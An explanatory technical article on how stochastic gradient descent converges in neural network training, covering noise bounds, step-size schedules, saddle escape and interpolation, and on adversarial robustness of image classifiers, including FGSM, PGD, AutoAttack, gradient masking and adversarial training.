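# Stochastic gradient descent: how it converges in neural network training, and how its noise and step sizes affect adversarial robustness

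## What do convergence, gradient noise and adversarial robustness mean?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is an algorithm that fits a model to data through many small corrections, each based on a few randomly chosen examples. SGD and close relatives such as Adam train nearly all neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers, and training changes the weights to lower the average loss over a set of examples. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) traces SGD to a 1951 procedure by Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro for solving an equation whose terms can be observed only with random error.

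A network with low loss on ordinary data can still fail on slightly altered data. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image, often invisible to a person, could make an accurate network misclassify it. Researchers call these altered images adversarial examples, and a model is adversarially robust to the extent that such changes do not cause it to make errors.

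### The update and its noise

Let θ stand for the weights, N for the number of training examples and ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on example i. The training loss L(θ) is the average of the N individual losses. Its gradient ∇L(θ), the vector of partial derivatives with respect to the weights, points in the direction of steepest increase, so a small step the other way lowers the loss. An exact gradient requires a pass over all N examples. SGD draws a random batch of B examples instead, averages their gradients and steps against the average:

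θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ, where gₜ = (1/B) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ), summed over the batch.

The factor η is the step size, also called the learning rate, and B is the batch size. The gradient noise is the difference gₜ − ∇L(θₜ). If every example has the same chance of entering the batch, this noise averages to zero, so it doesn't systematically push the steps in any direction.

Weissmann's notes bound the size of the noise with a short calculation. Suppose the gradient of one random example has expected squared distance at most c from the full gradient. The noise in a batch of B examples is the average of their deviations from the full gradient. Its square is 1/B² times the sum of B squared deviations and many cross terms between different examples. The cross terms average to zero because the draws are independent, which leaves at most (1/B²) × B × c = c/B. The variance therefore falls as 1/B and the typical length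 of the noise as 1/√B, so halving the noise takes four times as many examples per step. Most training code draws batches without repeating an example. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) note in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* that the variance then scales as 1/B − 1/N, where N is the number of examples in the dataset, so it vanishes when the batch contains the whole dataset.

### Convergence, curvature and interpolation

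Convergence can mean that the weights approach a fixed value, or only that the gradient shrinks towards zero. Most guarantees for neural networks concern the gradient, because their losses are not convex (bowl-shaped). Gradient noise hinders both kinds of convergence. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction, Weissmann bounds the expected squared distance e from the minimum after one more step by (1 − ημ)e + cη²/B, where η is the step size, B is the batch size and c is a constant. With a constant step size, this bound levels off at cη/(μB). Bringing it to zero requires a shrinking step size or a growing batch.

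A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero. It may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle point, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The function x₁² − x₂² has a saddle at the origin. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, helps tell these cases apart. If all its eigenvalues are positive, the stationary point is a strict local minimum. If some are positive and others negative, it is a saddle. If some are zero and the rest are positive, the point may or may not be a minimum. In Weissmann's example, x₁² − x₂⁴, the Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 2 and 0, but the origin is not a minimum because the function decreases away from it along x₂.

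Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, λ, of the Hessian. Near a minimum, moving the weights a short distance r along the corresponding eigenvector raises the loss by about ½λr², so at a flat minimum (small λ) the weights can move farther for the same rise in loss. A large network's Hessian is too big to store, but Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, measured λ by power iteration, repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian until it lined up with that eigenvector.

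Step size, noise and curvature come together in an approximation by McCandlish and colleagues. Write G for the full gradient, H for the Hessian and Σ for the covariance matrix of single-example gradients. To second order, the expected loss after one SGD step is

L − η‖G‖² + ½η² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B).

The second term is the step's progress in reducing the loss. The last is the increase in loss from curvature, and noise adds most to this increase when it points in sharp directions. Doubling η doubles the progress but quadruples the increase, so past some step size the loss is expected to rise. The formula describes a single step on a locally quadratic loss. McCandlish and colleagues call many of the assumptions behind their derivation unfounded, though its predictions about useful batch sizes were accurate to within an order of magnitude in their experiments.

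Many networks have more weights than training examples and can reach interpolation, where the loss on every example is zero. Since the usual losses cannot go below zero, each example's gradient is then also zero, and the gradient noise disappears at any batch size. Classifying every training example correctly is a weaker condition, because a correctly classified example can still have a positive loss.

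### Perturbations and the distance to the boundary

An adversarial perturbation δ is a change to the input x, with the weights held fixed, that turns a correct prediction into a wrong one while staying within a size limit ε. Two common measures of size are the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one coordinate. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.02 therefore lets every pixel value move by up to 0.02 at once. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, such a perturbation can have an ℓ2 norm of 0.02 × √3072 ≈ 1.1, so values of ε cannot be compared across the two norms. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under an attack of a stated type and size.

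A linear classifier shows where vulnerability comes from. It computes the score w·x and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. With w = (3, 4) and x = (1, 0.5), the score is 3 + 2 = 5. How far must x move before the score reaches zero?

- In ℓ2 the most efficient direction is straight against w. Each unit of distance lowers the score by ‖w‖₂ = √(9 + 16) = 5, so the required distance is 5/5 = 1. The perturbation is (−0.6, −0.8), and the input ends at (0.4, −0.3), where the score is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.
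- In ℓ∞ the best choice moves both coordinates by the full allowance, each in the direction that lowers the score. Every unit of allowance costs |3| + |4| = 7, the ℓ1 norm of w, so the required size is 5/7 ≈ 0.71.

In general, the distance to the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where b is any constant in the score and the norm is ℓ2 for ℓ2 perturbations and ℓ1 for ℓ∞ perturbations. If the score is held fixed, smaller weights mean a more distant boundary. Rescaling alone has no such effect, because doubling w and b doubles both the score and the norm and does not move the boundary.

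The ℓ1 norm also explains why high-dimensional inputs are easy to attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that if n weights have average magnitude m, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can shift the score by εmn. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight magnitude of 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the shift is about 6, even though no input value changes by more than 0.02.

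For a neural network, the gradient of the score with respect to the input x takes the place of w. Dividing the score by the norm of this gradient estimates the distance to the boundary. The estimate is exact for linear models, but for other models it is reliable only as far as the gradient stays roughly constant. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are linear enough for this picture to explain their vulnerability to adversarial examples. Later measurements count against the strong form of that claim. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divides the path from an image to its adversarial version into the pieces on which the network is exactly linear, and reports more pieces along adversarial directions than along random ones.

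### Attacks, and how a weak one misleads

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies the ℓ∞ recipe to a network in one step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss).

Each input value moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, this is the worst perturbation possible. With ε = 0.25 and pixel values between 0 and 1, it raised the error rate of one such classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%. For neural networks, it only approximates the worst perturbation, but it still fooled a maxout network 89.4% of the time on all ten digits.

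Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a multi-step variant of FGSM. It takes a small signed step of size α (unrelated to the training step size η), recomputes the input gradient at the new point and repeats. After each step it projects the input back into the permitted region, which in ℓ∞ means clipping every coordinate to within ε of its original value. Recomputing the gradient lets PGD follow a curved loss surface, which a single long step cannot do. *Soft Adversarial Training Can Retain Natural Accuracy* (2022) accordingly ranks it above one-step attacks.

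Both attacks give an upper bound on true robustness, because a failed search does not prove that no adversarial example exists. The bound can be very loose when the input gradients carry little information, a problem known as gradient masking. Multiplying the weights of the linear example by 100 raises the score to 500 but does not move the boundary, so an ℓ∞ perturbation slightly above 0.71 still flips the prediction. But the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), is now so flat at x that its gradient is of order e^(−500), which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Because the sign of zero is zero, FGSM returns the original input and PGD started from x does not move, so the model looks perfectly robust.

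AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, is the standard safeguard against overestimating robustness. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, one of them using a loss that does not flatten when the scores grow. The third searches for the nearest misclassified point, and the fourth is a random search that uses no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The measured robust accuracy is still an upper bound on the true value, but usually a much tighter one than FGSM gives.

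### Natural and adversarial training

Natural training uses unperturbed examples only. Adversarial training perturbs the examples during training, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a 2017 paper of that title, treats it as a problem in two layers:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ) ].

For each batch, an attack such as PGD first searches for damaging perturbations with the weights held fixed. SGD then updates the weights using the gradient at the perturbed inputs. By Danskin's theorem, this gradient gives a descent direction for the whole problem if the loss is continuously differentiable and the inner search has found a true maximum. PGD isn't guaranteed to find one, so the theorem motivates the procedure but doesn't fully justify it.

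Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a maxout network on an equal mix of clean and FGSM examples, which cut its error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size, ±ε on each pixel, still left an error of 86.2% on adversarial inputs. The 17.9% calls for some caution because examples crafted against the original network produced 19.6% error on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than examples crafted from its own gradients. An attack with full access to a model should do at least as well as one transferred from another model, so the trained network's gradients may have become less useful for crafting attacks.

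### Equal fit, unequal robustness

Natural training does not mention perturbations, and the data usually leave many weight settings open. Suppose that the linear model has a single training example, x = (1, 0.5), with target score 5. Every w with w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 5 fits it perfectly, yet the distance to the boundary varies:

| Weights w | Score | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
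| (4, 2) | 5 | 1.12 | 0.83 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0, 10) | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The training loss is zero in every row, so which solution is reached depends on the training procedure. With squared loss, each gradient is a multiple of x, so gradient descent can move only parallel to x. Started from zero, it ends at (4, 2), the most robust choice in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞. Started from (1, 3), it ends at (3, 4). An algorithm that followed only the sign of the gradient would go from zero to (3.33, 3.33). Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) analyse a three-dimensional regression task of this kind in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*. In their task, gradient descent and its signed version both reach nearly zero error on clean data but differ in their error under attack.

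Real networks show the same pattern. Yao and colleagues trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, at eight batch sizes, changing no other setting. All eight versions classified every training image correctly, and their accuracy on clean test images stayed between 76.8% and 79.3%. Under FGSM with ε = 0.02, however, test accuracy ranged from 3.8% to 32.6%, a gap that neither training accuracy nor clean test accuracy would have revealed. A stronger attack might lower the better figures and narrow that range, although Yao and colleagues saw no difference when they tried a ten-step version.

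## What is SGD guaranteed to reach when the loss is not convex?

On a smooth non-convex loss, SGD provably reaches weights where the gradient is small, but stronger guarantees need extra assumptions. Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019) note in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* that finding even an approximate global minimum is intractable in general, and so is testing whether a point is a local minimum or a high-order saddle, such as the origin for x₁² − x₂⁴. Theorists therefore usually aim for an ε-stationary point, where the gradient norm is at most ε. The loss at such a point can still be high, and proofs that training drives the loss to zero rely on further properties of the network.

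### The basic guarantee

In this section, f(θ) is the training loss and L is its smoothness constant. A loss is L-smooth if moving the weights by a distance r changes the gradient by at most Lr. For a twice-differentiable loss, this means every Hessian eigenvalue lies between −L and L at every setting of the weights. We assume that f is L-smooth, that the gradient noise has mean zero and variance at most σ²/B, and that the loss starts at most Δ above its lowest possible value.

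An L-smooth loss never rises above the parabola of curvature L that touches it at the current point:

f(θₜ₊₁) ≤ f(θₜ) + ∇f(θₜ)·(θₜ₊₁ − θₜ) + (L/2)‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖².

Now put in the SGD step, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = −ηgₜ, and average over the random batch, writing E for that average. The mean of gₜ is ∇f(θₜ), and the mean of ‖gₜ‖² is ‖∇f(θₜ)‖² plus the variance of the noise. Hence

E f(θₜ₊₁) ≤ f(θₜ) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇f(θₜ)‖² + Lη²σ²/(2B).

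This resembles the one-step formula of McCandlish and colleagues, with the worst allowed curvature L in place of the actual Hessian. The change turns a local approximation into an inequality that holds everywhere. If η ≤ 1/L, the factor 1 − Lη/2 is at least ½, and rearranging gives

(η/2)‖∇f(θₜ)‖² ≤ f(θₜ) − E f(θₜ₊₁) + Lη²σ²/(2B).

At η = 2/L the factor reaches zero and the inequality no longer implies any progress, although training often succeeds with larger steps. Adding the inequality over T steps makes the intermediate losses cancel, so the loss differences contribute at most Δ in total. Multiplying by 2/(ηT) then gives the guarantee:

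average over T steps of E‖∇f(θₜ)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + Lησ²/B.

The term 2Δ/(ηT) shrinks as the number of steps T grows. Each step taken at a large gradient lowers the loss on average, and the loss can fall by at most Δ in total, so large gradients cannot persist. The term Lησ²/B is a noise floor that more steps do not lower. It depends on the training settings only through the ratio η/B.

If L = 10, Δ = 2, σ² = 1, η = 0.01 and T = 100,000, the bound with B = 1 is 0.004 + 0.1 = 0.104, and almost all of it is the noise floor. With B = 100, the bound is 0.004 + 0.001 = 0.005. The corresponding gradient norms are about 0.32 and 0.07. The larger batch uses 100 times as many example gradients. Single-example steps with η = 0.0001 and T = 10,000,000 would use as many example gradients as the larger batch and give the same bound, because ηT and η/B are unchanged. By this measure, a large batch saves time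 only if the hardware can process its examples in parallel.

The proof gives only an upper bound, but a simple example shows that the floor exists. On the one-dimensional parabola f(θ) = ½Lθ², SGD with a constant step size and constant noise variance settles into a random fluctuation around the minimum. The variance of this fluctuation gives a mean squared gradient of (Lησ²/B)/(2 − Lη). With the numbers above and B = 1, this is 0.053, about half of the bound's 0.1.

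### The best fixed step size

A smaller η lowers the noise floor but leaves more distance to cover. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

η = √(2ΔB/(Lσ²T)).

If this value is at most 1/L, the bound becomes 2√(2ΔLσ²/(BT)). In the example with B = 1, the best step size is 0.002, each term of the bound is 0.02, and the total falls from 0.104 to 0.04. A step size ten times too large or too small makes the total about five times larger.

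To reach a gradient norm of ε, set the bound equal to ε² and solve for the number of steps:

T = 8ΔLσ²/(Bε⁴).

Ghadimi and Lan (2013) proved this rate in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*. They write it as 1/ε² rather than 1/ε⁴ because their ε bounds the squared gradient norm. Halving the target norm takes 16 times as many steps. With B = 1, the example takes 1.6 million steps for ε = 0.1 and 16 billion for ε = 0.01.

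Exact gradients would need far fewer steps than SGD. Setting η = 1/L gives T = 2ΔL/ε², or 4,000 steps for ε = 0.1. But each exact gradient requires computing N example gradients, for a total of 4,000N. On these bounds, SGD computes fewer example gradients whenever N is above 400, and 125 times fewer at N = 50,000.

The formula for η depends on Δ, L and σ, which nobody knows for a neural network. Ghadimi and Lan show that rough estimates can be enough to preserve the convergence rate. For example, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√T if L is overestimated by a factor of up to √T.

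The guarantee covers the average over the run, so the gradient at the last step may still be large. Ghadimi and Lan therefore return the weights from a randomly chosen step. Choosing the step with the smallest gradient would be better, but finding it would require accurate gradient estimates at every step. A single run can also return weights with a large gradient. By Markov's inequality, the squared gradient norm at the random step exceeds twice the bound on its expected value with probability at most ½. The chance that this happens in all of eight independent runs is at most 1/256. Their improved method therefore makes several short runs and uses a fresh sample of gradients to choose among the results.

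### No method does better under the same assumptions

Arjevani and colleagues prove that SGD's ε⁻⁴ rate is optimal, up to a constant factor, among algorithms that learn about an L-smooth loss only through its values and noisy gradients of variance σ². In the worst case, every such algorithm needs at least a constant times ΔLσ²/ε⁴ gradient queries, even if it uses randomness, remembers all earlier gradients or queries many points at once.

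The proof constructs a chain-like loss whose coordinates can only be discovered in a fixed order, at most one per exact gradient query. The gradient stays above ε until the algorithm has moved along roughly ΔL/ε² coordinates, so even with exact gradients, it needs about that many queries. Noise makes each coordinate take longer to discover. If the next coordinate's gradient entry has size ε, the noisy entry is ε/p with probability p and zero otherwise. The noise therefore has mean zero and variance of about ε²/p. Setting this variance equal to σ² gives p = ε²/σ², so the algorithm needs σ²/ε² queries on average to discover each coordinate. Multiplying this by the length of the chain gives a total of about ΔLσ²/ε⁴ queries. In the running example, with constants left out, that is 2,000 coordinates at 100 queries each.

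For convex losses, the number of gradient evaluations needed for the optimisation is added to the number needed to average out the noise, which gives a rate of ε⁻², whereas on the chain the two numbers are multiplied.

The lower bound concerns the worst loss in a very broad class, and the hard losses need a dimension that grows as ε shrinks, so it doesn't show that any particular neural network is this hard to train. With extra structure, fewer queries are enough. If the gradients of individual examples vary smoothly with the weights on average, variance-reduction methods such as SPIDER can compare the same example's gradient at two nearby points, which cancels much of the noise. They need on the order of ε⁻³ queries, and Arjevani and colleagues prove that this is optimal too. If the Hessian changes smoothly, a version of SGD with added perturbations and restarts needs on the order of ε^(−3.5)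 queries.

### Decreasing step sizes

A constant step size has a noise floor, so convergence to an exact stationary point requires steps that shrink. The classic conditions of Robbins and Monro are

Σηₜ = ∞ and Σηₜ² < ∞.

The infinite sum of step sizes lets the weights travel any distance, while the finite sum of squares limits the total effect of the noise. Weissmann proves a version of the basic guarantee for changing step sizes. Averaging squared gradient norms with weights proportional to the step sizes, the bound becomes

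2Δ/Σηₜ + (Lσ²/B)·Σηₜ²/Σηₜ.

The table applies it to the running example, with B = 1 and 100,000 steps numbered from t = 0.

| Step size | Distance term | Noise term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, constant | 0.0040 | 0.1000 | 0.1040 |
| 0.002, constant | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | 0.0400 |
| 0.1/√(t+1) | 0.0634 | 0.0192 | 0.0826 |
| 0.1/(t+1) | 3.3085 | 0.1361 | 3.4446 |

Only 0.1/(t+1) satisfies both Robbins–Monro conditions, yet its bound is by far the worst because its steps shrink so quickly that the first 100,000 add up to only 1.2. The schedule 0.1/√(t+1) has an infinite sum of squares, but its bound still goes to zero because Σηₜ² grows much more slowly than Σηₜ. Unlike the best constant step size, this schedule can be chosen without knowing T in advance.

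The Robbins–Monro conditions give a different kind of guarantee, one that holds with probability 1 for a single run. Under them, Weissmann proves that the loss converges to some finite value and that the gradient norm comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again. In the proof, the gap between the loss and its lower bound falls on average, apart from noise errors with a finite total, so it must converge. The total decrease Σηₜ‖∇f(θₜ)‖² is then finite as well, and since Σηₜ is infinite, the gradient norm cannot stay above any fixed positive level forever.

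This still allows the gradient to grow again after it gets close to zero, or the weights to wander. In 2020 Panayotis Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved a stronger result for a wide range of shrinking step sizes. They showed that, with probability 1, the weights stay bounded and approach a connected set of stationary points. Their proof assumes that the gradient does not approach zero far from the origin. The logistic loss violates this assumption when the model can classify every training example correctly, because the loss then keeps falling towards zero as the weights grow and has no minimum at finite weights.

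### How noise helps SGD leave saddle points

A saddle point has zero gradient, so it satisfies every guarantee so far. A saddle is strict if the Hessian there has a negative eigenvalue. The function x₁² − x₂² has a strict saddle at the origin. Gradient descent started at (1, 0) converges to it, because the gradient has no x₂ component anywhere on the line x₂ = 0. But any deviation from that line grows, because each step multiplies x₂ by 1 + 2η, or 1.02 if η = 0.01. At that rate, a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁰ in x₂ takes about 1,160 steps to grow to 1, while a random perturbation of 0.01 takes about 230.

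In 2015 Rong Ge and colleagues studied losses on which every stationary point is either a local minimum or a strict saddle. They proved that SGD with added noise gets close to a local minimum in a number of steps polynomial in the dimension and the required accuracy. In 2017 Chi Jin and colleagues proved a faster rate for gradient descent with exact gradients and occasional random perturbations. Their method takes about ε⁻² steps to find a point where the gradient norm is at most ε and no Hessian eigenvalue is much below zero. Up to logarithmic factors, finding an ordinary stationary point takes the same number of steps. In 2019 they extended the analysis to stochastic gradients with added noise, which take about ε⁻⁴ steps if each example's gradient varies smoothly with the weights. Without that condition, their bound is larger by a factor of the dimension.

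Both groups add noise that points in every direction, which SGD's own noise need not do. Suppose a network with two weights, a and b, computes the output abx, and every training example has target y = x. The loss on an example is ½x²(1 − ab)², and its gradient is −x²(1 − ab)·(b, a). The origin is a strict saddle, but every example's gradient is zero there, so there is no noise and SGD started at the origin never moves. SGD can also reach the saddle from other starting points. If b = −a, each example's gradient is parallel to that line, so SGD stays on the line for any batch size and, with small steps, converges to the saddle. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that SGD avoids strict saddles with probability 1, but they also require noise with some component in every direction.

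Random initialisation makes the bad line harmless because the chance of starting exactly on it is zero. In 2016, Jason Lee and colleagues proved in general that gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a strict saddle, even without noise. A year later, Simon Du and colleagues showed that the escape can take time exponential in the dimension. In these results, noise therefore mainly speeds up the escape.

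None of the escape theorems covers saddles that are not strict. If the network has a third weight, so that its output is abcx, all second derivatives of the loss are zero at the origin, although the loss decreases when a, b and c grow together. The strict-saddle assumption therefore fails even for a linear network with three layers.

### Assumptions that neural networks break

The global smoothness assumption fails most clearly. In the two-weight network, with inputs scaled so that x² averages 1, the fit is perfect at any point where ab = 1, and the largest Hessian eigenvalue there is a² + b². This equals 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). It has no upper limit, so no single L bounds it everywhere. Networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, also have kinks where the gradient jumps.

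One way to relax the assumption is (L₀, L₁)-smoothness, which allows curvature up to L₀ + L₁‖∇f‖. Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues proposed it in 2019 after they saw curvature rise and fall with the gradient norm while training language models. The function x⁴ meets the condition with L₀ = 16 and L₁ = 1, although its curvature 12x² is unbounded. Under this assumption, they proved that gradient clipping, which caps the length of each step, can converge much faster than gradient descent with a fixed step size. The condition allows high curvature only where the gradient is also large, so it fails on the curve ab = 1, where the gradient is zero and the curvature grows without limit.

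Bounded noise fails even for linear regression. Suppose a model wx has two training examples, x = 1 and x = 2, both with target 0 and loss ½(wx)². Their gradients are w and 4w, so the variance of a randomly chosen gradient is 2.25w², which grows without limit as w does. In 2020 Ahmed Khaled and Peter Richtárik analysed a weaker condition, which Weissmann states in the form

variance ≤ α(f − f*) + β‖∇f‖² + γ,

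where f* is the greatest lower bound of the loss and α, β and γ are non-negative constants. In the regression example f = 1.25w² and f* = 0, so the condition holds with α = 1.8 and the other constants zero.

The condition is natural for losses that are smooth and never negative. If example i has an Lᵢ-smooth loss ℓᵢ, a gradient step of size 1/Lᵢ lowers ℓᵢ by at least ‖∇ℓᵢ‖²/(2Lᵢ). Since the loss cannot go below zero, ‖∇ℓᵢ‖² ≤ 2Lᵢℓᵢ. Averaged over the examples, the squared gradient norm is at most 2f times the largest Lᵢ, so a bound on the loss f also bounds the gradient noise.

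In the proof of the basic guarantee, the α term lets the excess loss grow by a factor of up to 1 + αLη²/2B per step. Over T steps, this compounds to a modest constant if η is of order 1/√T, as the best fixed step size is. Khaled and Richtárik therefore recover the ε⁻⁴ rate. Their result still requires smoothness, so it does not cover the two-weight network.

### Bounded weights and the 2026 results

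If the weights stay in a bounded region, the loss only needs to be smooth inside that region, which holds for most smooth networks. Many proofs assume that the weights stay bounded, while others derive this from global smoothness, which is the property in doubt. Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, prove that the weights stay bounded for deep linear networks. These networks multiply their input by N weight matrices in turn, with no activation functions between them. They can represent only linear functions, but for N ≥ 2 their squared loss is non-convex and not globally smooth.

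Their proof adds a penalty λ(½‖W‖²)^β to the loss, where ‖W‖² is the sum of all squared weights and β is at least N. The gradient of the data loss grows at most like ‖W‖^(2N−1), while the gradient of the penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero, grows like ‖W‖^(2β−1). If β > N, the penalty's gradient is the larger of the two outside some radius for every possible batch, so small enough steps cannot carry the weights far beyond that radius. If β = N, this also requires a large enough λ.

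With the weights confined, Nguegnang and colleagues compare SGD with gradient flow, the continuous path that gradient descent follows as its steps become infinitely small. Over any fixed stretch, the gap between SGD and the flow shrinks to zero as training goes on. The flow lowers the loss everywhere except at stationary points, so SGD can accumulate only at those points. They conclude that, with probability 1, the loss converges, and the gradient and the distance to the set of stationary points both go to zero, which is stronger than showing only that the gradient is repeatedly small.

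The result does not cover ordinary weight decay (β = 1), which is too weak a penalty for the proof, and the case without any penalty is still open. A network that fits the data perfectly isn't a stationary point of the penalised loss unless all its weights are zero, so the limit generally does not fit the data perfectly.

The permitted step sizes are also very small. In one of their experiments, with three layers and λ = 10⁻⁵, the constants they report imply a first step size of about 3 × 10⁻⁵. In other runs they used β = 2 and step sizes of 0.9/(t+1)^0.4, which is outside the theorem's conditions, and the weights still stayed bounded, so the conditions are probably much stricter than necessary.

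Stronger results hold without gradient noise. In *Convergence of Gradient Flow for Learning Convolutional Neural Networks*, Diederen, Rauhut and Terstiege (2026) study linear convolutional networks, in which each layer applies one small filter across the whole input. They prove that, under a mild condition on the data, gradient flow on the squared loss converges to a stationary point from every start, with no penalty needed. The hard part is again to show that the weights stay bounded, and they do this by treating the filters as coefficients of polynomials.

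In *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods*, Ibragimov and Jentzen (2026) study non-linear networks trained with gradient descent, momentum, Adam and several other methods, using suitably shrinking step sizes. They assume that the weights stay bounded and that the activation function is analytic, which allows softplus and GELU but excludes ReLU. Near a stationary point of the resulting loss, the gradient cannot be too small compared with the difference between the current loss and the loss at that point. This limits the total length of the path, so the weights converge to a single point instead of drifting along a flat valley. However, the analysis uses full gradients, and no result here combines a non-linear network, ordinary SGD and a proof that the weights stay bounded.

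### Which stationary point?

Diederen and colleagues summarise earlier work showing that, in fully connected linear networks, gradient flow and gradient descent with small enough steps essentially reach a global minimum from almost every starting point. This result doesn't determine which global minimum they reach, and the global minima usually form a large set. In the two-weight network, they are the points on the curve ab = 1. They all give the same function, but their sharpness ranges from 2 upwards.

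In other models the choice changes the function itself. In the earlier example of a linear model with a single training point, the weights (4, 2) and (0, 10) both have zero loss and zero gradient, so they are equally good stationary points for every ε. Yet the training point's ℓ2 distance to the boundary is more than twice as large with (4, 2). Step size and batch size affect the convergence bounds only through the distance still to travel and the height of the noise floor, and neither quantity distinguishes (4, 2) from (0, 10).

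## When does SGD drive a neural network's training loss to zero?

SGD with a constant step size provably drives the training loss to zero if the gradient is large wherever the loss is large and some setting of the weights fits every training example. Very wide networks meet both conditions with high probability near their random starting weights. Ordinary networks are far narrower than the proofs require, yet many still reach a loss close to zero. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the training labels with random ones, and their networks fitted those too, so reaching a low training loss cannot depend on the labels making sense. The usual explanation is that the networks have more weights than examples, but this only makes it plausible that a perfect fit exists and doesn't explain how SGD finds it.

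### From a small gradient to a small loss

As in the last section, f is the training loss and L its smoothness constant. We also assume that the lowest possible loss is zero. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, in the form that Bassily, Belkin and Ma (2018) use in *On exponential convergence of SGD in non-convex over-parametrized learning*, requires a constant α > 0 such that, for all weights θ,

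‖∇f(θ)‖² ≥ α f(θ).

Dividing by α gives f ≤ ‖∇f‖²/α, so a small gradient now implies a small loss. If α = 0.1, a squared gradient norm of 0.005 means a loss of at most 0.05. A stationary point must therefore have zero loss, so there are no saddles or poor local minima.

The PL inequality does not require convexity. In the two-weight network with output abx, the loss is ½(1 − ab)², and its minima form the curve ab = 1. This loss is not convex, because the minima of a convex function include every point on the straight line between any two of them. The squared gradient norm is (a² + b²)(1 − ab)², or 2(a² + b²) times the loss, so the inequality holds with α = 2 wherever a² + b² ≥ 1. It fails at the origin, a saddle where the gradient is zero but the loss is ½.

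With exact gradients and η ≤ 1/L, each step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇f‖², and hence by at least (ηα/2)f. The loss therefore converges geometrically, since each step multiplies it by at most 1 − ηα/2. Gradient noise of constant variance σ²/B adds up to Lη²σ²/(2B) to the expected loss per step, so the bound on the expected loss levels off at Lησ²/(αB). Li and Wu (2026) state in *A Stochastic Gradient Algorithm for Non-Separable Optimization with Convergence Guarantee* that inequalities of the PL type do not remove a noise floor, and that exact convergence at a fixed step size also needs noise that vanishes.

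### Why the noise vanishes at a perfect fit

Interpolation supplies the vanishing noise. Let M be the largest smoothness constant of any single example's loss. As the last section showed, the examples' squared gradient norms average at most 2Mf, so the noise variance falls to zero along with the loss. For batches of one example, the smoothness inequality and the PL inequality then give

E f(θₜ₊₁) ≤ f − η‖∇f‖² + LMη²f ≤ (1 − ηα + LMη²) f.

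Every term on the right is a multiple of f, so there is no floor. The best step size in this bound is η = α/(2LM), which shrinks the expected loss by a factor of 1 − α²/(4LM) per step. For batches of B examples drawn with replacement, the best step size is

η = αB / (L(2M + α(B − 1))),

and the factor is 1 − ηα/2. The step size grows almost in proportion to B for small batches and approaches 1/L once B is well above 2M/α, after which larger batches bring little.

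These constants come from minimising the inequality in the proof by Bassily and colleagues. For B = 1, the step size printed in their theorem is twice as large, and the bound no longer guarantees progress. On f = ½θ², for example, the printed step size is 2, so each step only flips the sign of θ. This error does not affect the geometric convergence result.

A model with one weight shows both the convergence and the return of the loss floor. Suppose two examples have losses ½e² and (3/2)e², with curvatures 1 and 3, where e is the distance of the weight from a value that fits both. With η = 0.2 and one random example per step, SGD multiplies e by either 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 or 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4. The mean of e² is therefore multiplied by (0.64 + 0.16)/2 = 0.4 at each step. The general bound, with L = 2, M = 3 and α = 4, gives a factor of 0.44. Exact gradients would give 0.36, so the noise slows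 convergence here but does not stop it.

Now suppose errors in the labels move the first example's best weight up by 0.3 and the second's down by 0.1. The average loss is still lowest at e = 0, but it is 0.03 there, and the two examples' gradients are −0.3 and +0.3. Each step adds 0.2² × 0.3² = 0.0036 to the mean of e². The mean settles at 0.0036/(1 − 0.4) = 0.006, where this addition balances the shrinkage. Starting from e = 1, the mean of e² changes as follows.

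| Steps | Labels agree | Labels conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.0068 |
| 20 | 0.00000001 | 0.0060 |

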